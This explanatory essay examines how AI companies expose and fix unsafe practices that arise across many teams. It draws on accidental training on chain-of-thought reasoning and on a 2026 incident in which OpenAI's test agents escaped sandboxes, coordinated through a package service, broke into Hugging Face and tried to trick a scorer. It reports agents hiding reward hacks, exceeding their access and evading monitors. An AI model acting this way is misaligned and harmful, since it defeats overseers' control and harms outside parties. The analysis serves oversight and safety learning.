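# How AI developers surface and correct unsafe practices when no one person is at fault

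## What is an unsafe practice that is no one person's fault?

An unsafe practice is a repeated way of working that raises the chance of serious harm, whether or not it breaks a rule. At companies that build advanced AI systems, such practices often result from decisions that several teams made separately, each for decent reasons. Nobody intended the result, and often nobody could see all of it. The main ways for employees, contractors and outside evaluators to expose such a practice and get it corrected are non-punitive reviews, incident reporting systems and whistleblowing.

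A large developer splits the work of building a model among many groups. Research and training teams design the model, assemble its data and train it. Evaluation teams measure what it can do and how it behaves. Security teams guard the company's systems and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Safety teams study how a model might cause harm and build safeguards. Leadership decides what to train and when to release it, and the board of directors oversees leadership. The boundaries between these groups differ from company to company and change often.

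Sometimes one team checks another's work. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from the developer Anthropic described a report of about 60 pages arguing that the company's model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. A separate internal team with the same information checked the facts and wrote a critique. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

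Much of this work depends on a safety framework, which is a developer's published set of commitments on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards each level of risk requires. Google published its own in May 2024 and had reached a third version by September 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a framework covering four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. The framework also included an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Assessments under such a framework are long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages, with separate chapters on misuse, safeguards and loss of control. But a framework commits a company to look for dangers it has already thought of, and the example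 below arose in ordinary training code.

### Training on the reasoning by accident

Recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can use this text, called the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. Models can learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes find a shortcut, or "reward hack", that earns the score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

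In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to stop models from taking shortcuts by penalising any reasoning that mentioned one. They reported in *CoT Monitoring* that light pressure of this kind helped, but that under heavy pressure the models hid their intent and still took shortcuts at a significant rate. They concluded that developers may have to accept worse performance in order to keep strong pressure off the reasoning. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all since reported training in which the scoring had access to the written reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI did this by mistake.

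Google's case has the clearest measurements. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety and security for its new model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted the figures from Google's longer report. To estimate the effect of training on the reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During the run, features of the solutions that go with shortcuts rose by 26%, while the vocabulary of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. Anyone who judged the first run by its reasoning alone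 would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

The error at Anthropic affected models in use. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error occurred in three areas: tasks on graphical computer interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

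*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two more cases at the same company. One was a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training. In the other, the older Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to training, apparently because priorities were unclear about whether to prevent this at all. Opus 4.6 therefore had two faults of the same kind. Anthropic noticed the tiny one and disclosed it in the document that accompanied the model's release, but the far larger one carried over into Mythos Preview.

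At OpenAI, graders (language models that score transcripts) had access to the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that this affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the fault by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector it had built. Anthropic's passage on the 8% error does not explain how staff found it, and the Google passage that Cheng quotes does not explain how the exposure arose or how staff noticed it. None of these accounts names an individual as the cause.

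How much damage the errors did is unclear. OpenAI compared grader scores with and without the reasoning and found no measurable difference, and its measure of how well the reasoning exposes misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. The reviewer at Redwood Research thought this evidence removed about 80% of the added worry about deploying the models. The remaining worry is about rare effects. If a model had mentioned dangerous goals in one attempt in a thousand and training had taught it to stop mentioning them, neither check would have detected the change. Google measured a large effect, but in a small run outside production.

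Anthropic judged that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes posed no significant safety risk in a model of this capability, but said that this level of care would not be enough for more capable models. Redwood Research notes in Anthropic's favour that the company rests little of its safety case on the reasoning, and does not take the incidents as typical of its work. That is a fair reason to doubt that these particular models are dangerous, but a weaker reason to relax about a way of working that let the same kind of error into several models.

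### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He rejected assigning all the responsibility to the person at the top, who may have known little and controlled less. He also rejected assigning it to the organisation as a whole, because then no member has anything in particular to answer for. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Someone who was one cause among many can still be responsible by those tests.

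Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 paper on accountability in a computerized society. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Software faults, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early complaints all contributed. Besides many hands, Nissenbaum described three barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software makers claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability.

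Anthropic's 8% error shows how an unsafe practice can involve many people. Redwood Research guesses, in what it calls wild speculation, that many groups were building training environments (each a task together with the code that scores it) in parallel. In that case, any group could have exposed the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none did.

Suppose the guess is right. An engineer who wrote a faulty environment contributed to the outcome, but may never have heard that the reasoning was off limits. The researchers who cared about that rule did not write the environments. Whoever approved the training run relied on checks. Anthropic describes screening its environments before training for reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards, but that description does not mention exposed reasoning. Each of these people has a respectable answer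 to Thompson's questions, but no one had the job of checking the environments for exposed reasoning.

Nissenbaum's point about bugs applies here too. "Technical error" is accurate, but it makes the event sound like something no one could have prevented. Redwood Research estimates that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the fault in the earlier models, and a couple of person-weeks enough to set up a process that would catch most faults of this type. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of samples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that all 100 are free of it is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error in Opus 4.6. It also works only if the person reading the samples knows to look for exposed reasoning.

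### Blame and repair

Backward-looking responsibility concerns who caused an outcome and whether they deserve blame for it, while forward-looking responsibility concerns who must now put things right and keep them right. Thompson's tests of contribution and knowledge help with blame, but they do not settle who should do the repair. That depends more on who has the skill and the authority, so the repair may fall to someone who had no part in causing the fault.

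The repairs in this example don't depend on finding out who was at fault. OpenAI's detector works no matter who wrote the faulty code. So does a test proposed by Redwood Research, which changes only the reasoning in randomly chosen recorded attempts and checks whether the score changes. If it does, the reasoning is leaking into the grade. These repairs do need an owner and clear decision rights, meaning agreement on who may stop, change or restart an activity. A detector that raises an alarm during an expensive training run is of limited use if nobody knows who may halt the run.

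This is how accountability, the duty to explain what one did and to put it right, can exist without blame. But people who were blameless for an error of this kind can come to deserve blame if they leave its cause in place, because once a company has found one such error, ignorance is a weaker excuse for the next. Redwood Research argues, for example, that after Anthropic noticed the small fault in Opus 4.6, it should have reworked its process to prevent any repeat.

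### Three cases that look alike from outside

A model trained on its own reasoning looks the same regardless of what people inside the company knew. In an honest error spread across teams, nobody knew all the relevant facts, and those who knew some of them acted reasonably on what they knew. The account of OpenAI's error fits that description.

A risk that leaders knowingly accept is different, because someone made the decision and can be asked to defend it, even if outsiders think it was wrong. By April 2026, Anthropic knew about the 8% error, and Mythos Preview was in heavy use inside the company and available to a small set of customers. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for its previous models, and published its reasons. The model's initial internal deployment was closer to the first case, since Anthropic acknowledges that it was unaware at the time of the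 level of risk the model posed.

In concealed wrongdoing, people know of a danger or breach and hide it from those entitled to know, such as the board, evaluators or regulators. Nothing in these disclosures suggests that this happened. If a manager had learned of the exposed reasoning and removed it from the risk report, but left in a claim that training never touched the reasoning, that would have been concealed wrongdoing, even though the faulty code would have been the same.

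Telling these cases apart requires evidence of who knew what, when they knew it, whom they told, and whether the person who accepted the risk had the authority to do so. Outsiders seldom have that evidence. Redwood Research found OpenAI's analysis very reasonable if the gaps in it were innocent, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had reported selectively. OpenAI filled several gaps after seeing a draft of the review. Anthropic withheld parts of its own report for security and commercial reasons. It gave its technical staff the full text and said that some external reviewers would get it too, with an invitation to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

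Some events don't fit clearly into any one of these cases. With Opus 4, Anthropic does not seem to have clearly decided whether training on the reasoning was a mistake, so it is hard to say that anyone made an error or accepted a risk.

### The three mechanisms

A non-punitive review examines how a failure happened and what has to change. It begins once somebody knows that something has gone wrong, and the company does not use its findings to discipline people for honest errors. Under a rule called a just culture, which separates honest error from recklessness, this protection does not cover reckless acts.

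Incident and near-miss reporting starts earlier, when someone notices something odd. An incident is a failure of a system or safeguard that caused or could have caused harm, and a near miss is an incident that did no harm because of luck or a last safeguard. A reporting system gathers accounts of both so that someone can compare them across teams and find out what keeps going wrong, and where. For example, several reports of exposed chains of thought from different models show that a check is missing, which a single bug report would not show.

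Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger through a channel other than the normal chain of management, either inside or outside the company. It lets others act when the responsible managers will not, or when those managers are hiding the problem. An honest error seldom calls for whistleblowing at first, because managers who learn of the error usually have little reason to defend it. The normal route for a warning is escalation, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act. Escalation can fail even when nobody is hiding anything, and warnings inside OpenAI did not prevent the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

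## How did warnings inside OpenAI fail to prevent the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the leaders who handled the July 5 signs did not know what colleagues had already found. Nearly all the dates come from two documents that OpenAI published on August 26, a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

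OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never meant for release, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The research model did most of the damage. Each copy of a model ran as an agent, working through its task in many steps with tools such as a command line. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

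The agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used it to leave notes for one another. Staff came across these notes twice before anyone in charge understood their significance.

### Late May: a team sees the first signs

An agent in a training run posted the first note on the board on May 12, asking others for a file it could not find. By May 26, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet from runs that were supposed to have no access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access. In its report, OpenAI does not name the team or explain what the team did with the observation.

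Whatever the team made of the sighting, it was not escalated to the leaders who ran the response in July. The team may also not have recognized it as a warning. A note from one agent to another could seem like a mere curiosity, because agents sometimes leave files in shared systems as a kind of memory, and OpenAI trains its models to work together in other settings. Forbidden internet access is harder to dismiss, because it means that a control has failed.

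In May and June, while the board and the route to the internet were open, OpenAI was training the research model that later drove the break-in. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that two behaviours had increased during training: serious unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, and probing of systems outside the task. Some of the probing had earned reward, so training had reinforced it. A warning that reached the right people in May might therefore have led OpenAI to close the hole in the sandbox and also changed how the model behaved.

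### June 27: responders find the message board and the test goes on

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

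The responders had the right explanation for what they saw, but they seem to have lacked a sense of how serious it was and a rule for judging that. OpenAI does not give their reasoning. One plausible guess is that, because ExploitGym is a hacking test, traffic that looked like hacking could have seemed a normal part of it. A security responder mainly wants to know whether an intruder has got in, and none had. A researcher who studies whether models pursue the goals they are given might have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating at all. OpenAI later conceded that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it can take several kinds of specialist.

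On-call staff "advised" against stopping, but it is unclear, at least from the outside, who received that advice and who had the final say. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was not settled in June. Meanwhile, the agents kept control of Artifactory for another week and used it to install their own code.

### July 4 to 7: leaders act on half the story

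Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline. The outage led to an alert on July 5, and OpenAI opened a security incident, which it had not done after two earlier sightings of the agents' behaviour.

Responders acted quickly, and their work would have been respectable for an ordinary software flaw. They found an unauthorised user account and the code that the agents had installed. They took the service down the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of July 6 they had blocked the known route to administrator control, stopped giving new runs the login that many runs had shared, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

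The people in charge had the authority to shut the service down, and did, but they did not recognize the underlying problem. According to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the messages were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. OpenAI had also preserved the broken service's storage, so the messages were probably there for anyone who thought to look. Rebuilding the service also wiped the live board, which removed the visible symptom, but the agents still had the habits they had learned in training.

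Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's report does not state who approved the restart, or whether anyone first had to show that the agents would stay contained. The security team had dealt with the flaw, but nobody appears to have been responsible for determining whether the same models would look for a new way out. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again. Later that day, one of them started a new message board using a different method.

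### July 8 to 21: OpenAI finds out from another intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, and it ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight from this incident. But the agents' written reasoning was often blunt. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably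 unauthorized".

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had breached its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of credentials. The alert was triggered by a second intrusion, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research systems, and not by the attack on Hugging Face. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI was lucky that the agents had also attacked its own systems, and that the alarm still worked when they did.

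On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its inquiry. From then on, people at OpenAI recognized the problem, escalated it, and had the authority to act on it. OpenAI informed executives, blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company, and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

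OpenAI did not stop everything as soon as it decided to. Staff had reported by July 23 that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found and shut down one more version that was still in light use. Whoever has full authority to stop a model also needs a way to find every copy of it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the work. They had six days to get through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

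The investigation added things that OpenAI's account did not contain. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had worked out a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They feared, however, that the automatic scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. (The fear was mistaken. The agents had read a public description of the test, and OpenAI's own version of the scorer made no such check.)

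None of this concerns the people at OpenAI because of the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited the period to July 7 to 13, which left out the sightings in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators took no payment. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. OpenAI's account of who knew what is therefore uncorroborated.

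In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) acknowledged the investigators' standing but objected to the conditions they worked under. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and decided what they could see. It gave them a much fuller set of data only near the end, and Greenblatt wrote that this greatly changed their understanding of events. They never had access to the research model behind 95% of the agents. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. Jackson and Ford gave June 26, rather than July 7, as the start of the period the investigators were allowed to examine, but staff decisions would have been out of scope even with the earlier date.

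OpenAI's own 37-page report describes the agents' actions almost minute by minute for parts of July, but spends only a few sentences on people's decisions. It covers the on-call staff's June 27 advice in one sentence and gives no reasons for it. Forlini noted other gaps, including the instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and found the report less technical than the one Hugging Face published in July.

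OpenAI acknowledged that its August 26 technical report focused on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it had responded to early signs. The report says the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's post for general readers from the same day says they "should have". With "should have", OpenAI admits that it fell short of a standard, not only that it missed a chance. The post also says that weak escalation contributed to the incident.

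Legal inquiries may reveal more about how the people involved acted. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. An investigator with a subpoena isn't limited by the company's choice of dates. Cotra made a similar point when she argued that outside inquiries should not depend on a company's goodwill.

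### Older warnings about security

In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board of directors. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

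They complained that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

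OpenAI answered that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the models' weights. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Two people told AsiaOne that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One of them said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to that work in August, the month after the break-in.

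These warnings relate only indirectly to the Hugging Face case, because they were about people stealing secrets from OpenAI, while the incident involved agents breaking out of a test. They do not prove that leaders knew agents might do this. The accounts are also anonymous, and a company of this size will always have staff who want more spent on security. If the five people are right, the warnings suggest that leaders had heard for years that internal controls were weak, and that some staff saw little come of it.

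### Does "no individual fault" fit the case?

Thompson's problem of many hands fits the origins of the incident well. Someone chose a test whose creators had cautioned that some tasks might be impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone else trained the research model to be persistent, which is useful in long projects but made it slow to give up on a hopeless one. Other people set up the package service with a single login shared by many runs, or trained models to cooperate. Each choice has an ordinary justification, and few people would have been in a position to see what the choices would do in combination.

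It also fits the leaders of the July 5 response, judged by what they knew, which they acted on quickly. Why they did not have the other facts is a question about how information moved through the company.

On June 27, by contrast, identifiable people looked at the right evidence and made a recommendation that turned out badly. By Thompson's tests, the on-call staff contributed to the outcome and were only partly ignorant, since they knew about the board and the movement through the network. Whether they knew about the forbidden internet access in May is not public. They had no rule on when to stop a run, so their advice looks more like an honest misjudgement than recklessness, and punishing them would make little sense on these facts. They could still explain what they weighed, which would probably help the next person on call more than most of the technical timeline.

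The decision to leave the tests unmonitored is harder to excuse. To measure a model's full hacking ability, OpenAI had to remove the safeguards that block hacking, but it could still have monitored the tests. A monitor that reads the chain of thought and alerts a person doesn't change the score unless someone intervenes. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring more on internal coding than on research. That choice left some of its most capable models with both fewer safeguards and less supervision. Someone had the authority to make that choice or let it stand. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have published records that show whether the company accepted the risk or nobody had thought about it.

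The published accounts contain no sign of concealment. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. But no outsider has examined staff conduct, so the lack of such signs is less reassuring than it would be after a full inquiry.

### What OpenAI changed

To address the gaps in how it handled warnings, OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will grade behaviour by severity and set out which kinds staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part in a response and specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders, and approve a restart. If the rule on restarts had existed on July 7, someone would have had to explicitly approve resuming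 the tests.

Most of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" the severity framework and "will identify" the teams. It already requires monitors that read the chain of thought for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor detects worrying activity, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

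In June the test went on because nobody had shown that it had to stop, but under the new pause rule, a test that sets off a severe alert stops unless someone can show that the alert is wrong. The responders of June 27 could not have shown that, since they had just confirmed that the activity was real. Pausing about an hour after detection would also have been fast enough to matter. More than 50 agents had joined the July message board within a few hours of its first message, but the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers came more than two days later.

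The 30-minute rule might not apply to a similar case. OpenAI describes it only for the monitors that read reasoning, and the alert on June 27 came from a network security tool. The rule also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide in advance which behaviour counts as severe. In June, trained responders did not think that agents coordinating through a package service was grounds for stopping.

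OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Sabin, it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, as well. Such a pause gives people time to fix problems, but it doesn't settle who will speak up once the work restarts.

The new rule would be least likely to catch the late May sighting, because it came from people who noticed something odd, not from a monitor whose alarm somebody then had to disprove. OpenAI promises that its procedure will also cover misbehaviour that employees detect, so that someone assesses it and passes it on. That will work only if an employee who sees an agent leaving notes decides that it is worth reporting and does not assume that another team is already handling it.

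## Why do people notice a hazard and not report it when many share responsibility?

An employee who sees something odd, as a team at OpenAI did in late May, will report it only if they think it is dangerous, believe they are responsible for reporting it, and expect reporting it to do some good. Most of the research on why people stay silent comes from outside AI, and it points to several causes that need different remedies.

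### Waiting for someone else

In 1964, the New York Times reported that 38 people witnessed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and that none helped. Later research has questioned that account, but the report prompted an experiment on diffusion of responsibility. This is the idea that each witness feels less pressure to act when others are present, because they all share the duty and any blame, and someone else may already have acted.

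Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One recorded student mentioned being prone to seizures, and later became incoherent, begged for help and began to choke. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student could not know what the others were doing. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell an assistant down the hall.

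| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only witness reported the seizure within the six minutes allowed, but only 62% of those who believed there were four other witnesses did. No student who had waited three minutes went on to report it.

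Many of the silent students had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these students were still unable to decide whether to report. Students in the larger groups said the presence of others had not affected them. If a company asks its staff why they did not report something, they may therefore answer honestly without identifying the cause.

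The experiment resembles office life in that the students only had to tell someone in charge, much as an employee does when escalating a warning. But the groups were small, and the emergency was sudden and over in minutes.

The results also look less bleak for the victim, whose estimated chance of getting help was about the same for each group size. If each of n witnesses reports independently with probability p, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the shares in the table, this is 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. Larger groups mainly delayed help. Within 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone witness and none from a group of five. Colleagues are probably less independent than the formula assumes, because they may all stay silent for the same reason, such as believing that the security team already knows.

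*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with another person beside them. When he was large and threatening, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that people recognize a grave danger faster and hesitate less.

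*Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 real public conflicts recorded by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in 90.9% of the time, and each additional bystander raised the odds of someone helping by about 10%. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as help, so the figure does not mean that bystanders usually stopped the fight. The finding also does not refute the 1968 result, because each person can be less likely to act in a crowd even though the chance that at least one person helps is higher.

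People watching a street fight can see that it is a fight and whether anyone has stepped in. An engineer who finds a strange file on a shared server can't see whether it is a hazard or whether anyone has reported it. The engineer's situation is closer to the intercom experiment, so I expect diffusion of responsibility to be stronger in a large company than in those street fights.

### How O-ring damage became normal

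People sometimes don't report a hazard because they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: a group keeps accepting departures from what its own design predicted until they seem ordinary. She developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

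The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article on what firefighters could learn from Challenger, Vaughan (1997) called this first acceptance the critical decision because it set the precedent for later ones.

Thiokol blamed the erosion on holes in the putty that shielded the rings. It calculated that gas through such a hole could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Engineers went from asking why the rings were eroding at all to asking whether the erosion was within the limit. When two more rings eroded in February 1984, NASA cited these figures in its problem records and concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches".

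Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, described a five-step sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage, formally acknowledged it as a possible danger, analysed it, and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. Each safe return made it easier to accept the risk the next time.

The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Engineers would fix a suspected cause, and then several flights would come back undamaged. In January 1985, after three very cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past a primary ring and reached the backup. Engineers suspected the cold but thought such weather unlikely to recur, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data. NASA had also raised the air pressure it used to test the seals, which helped position the rings but blew more holes in the putty. After that change, more than half of the missions had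 damage or leakage at the main booster joints. Engineers had predicted more erosion, so when it appeared, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

Engineers could accept all this because they trusted the backup ring. NASA formally reclassified the joint in December 1982, after tests showed that the backup might not seal once pressure built up. But managers at NASA and Thiokol kept treating the ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases, and some documents still had the old classification long afterwards.

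On the eve of the launch, with record cold forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. They had put their charts together in a hurry. Some of the data had supported earlier decisions to fly, and one chart showed ring damage at 75°F. NASA managers attacked the analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) later noted that the usual burden of proof had been reversed, so the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. They could not, partly because nobody had run the temperature tests a year earlier.

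### What got lost between units

Normalization explains why the people closest to the boosters accepted the damage, but not why nobody else stopped them. Vaughan explains that with structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information can conceal how serious a problem is, even when nobody is hiding anything.

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the doubts and conflicting data. The November 1981 erosion did not come up in the top-level review before the next flight. Outside safety regulators visited only occasionally, and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

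In January 1978, the head of the rocket motor branch at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center warned his superior in a memo that hot gas leaks could cause "catastrophic failure". A year later, having heard nothing, he sent a second memo. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

The conference call on the eve of the Challenger launch involved 34 people at three sites. When Thiokol's staff went off the line to talk among themselves, people at the other sites thought the launch was about to be cancelled, and the senior decision maker at Marshall was listing whom to call to stop it. Four Thiokol managers then overruled their engineers and came back on the line to recommend launching. Someone at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah still objected, but people elsewhere who supported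 them didn't know that, and the engineers didn't know they had this support.

Some people reject Vaughan's view that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. The Presidential Commission blamed NASA managers for playing down the problem and overriding engineers. Vaughan answered that managers and engineers had accepted the risk together for years, and that the commission had called as witnesses the seven working engineers who opposed the launch but none who favoured it. When she showed her account to Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly, he complained, "You make us sound like puppets."

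His complaint is fair as far as the last night goes, because the engineers did object and particular managers did overrule them. It has less force against the history before that, in which those same engineers had repeatedly recommended flying. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports Vaughan. NASA had redesigned the joint and replaced managers, but then came to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank in much the same way. The Columbia board added that the readiness review, which required everyone's signature, in effect made no one accountable. (Vaughan worked with the board on that part of its report, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.)

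### Fear and futility

People may also recognize a hazard, know that they are responsible for reporting it, and still keep quiet. Some Thiokol engineers later testified that management's authority had intimidated them. Such silence is hard to measure because an organization has no record of the reports people decided not to make.

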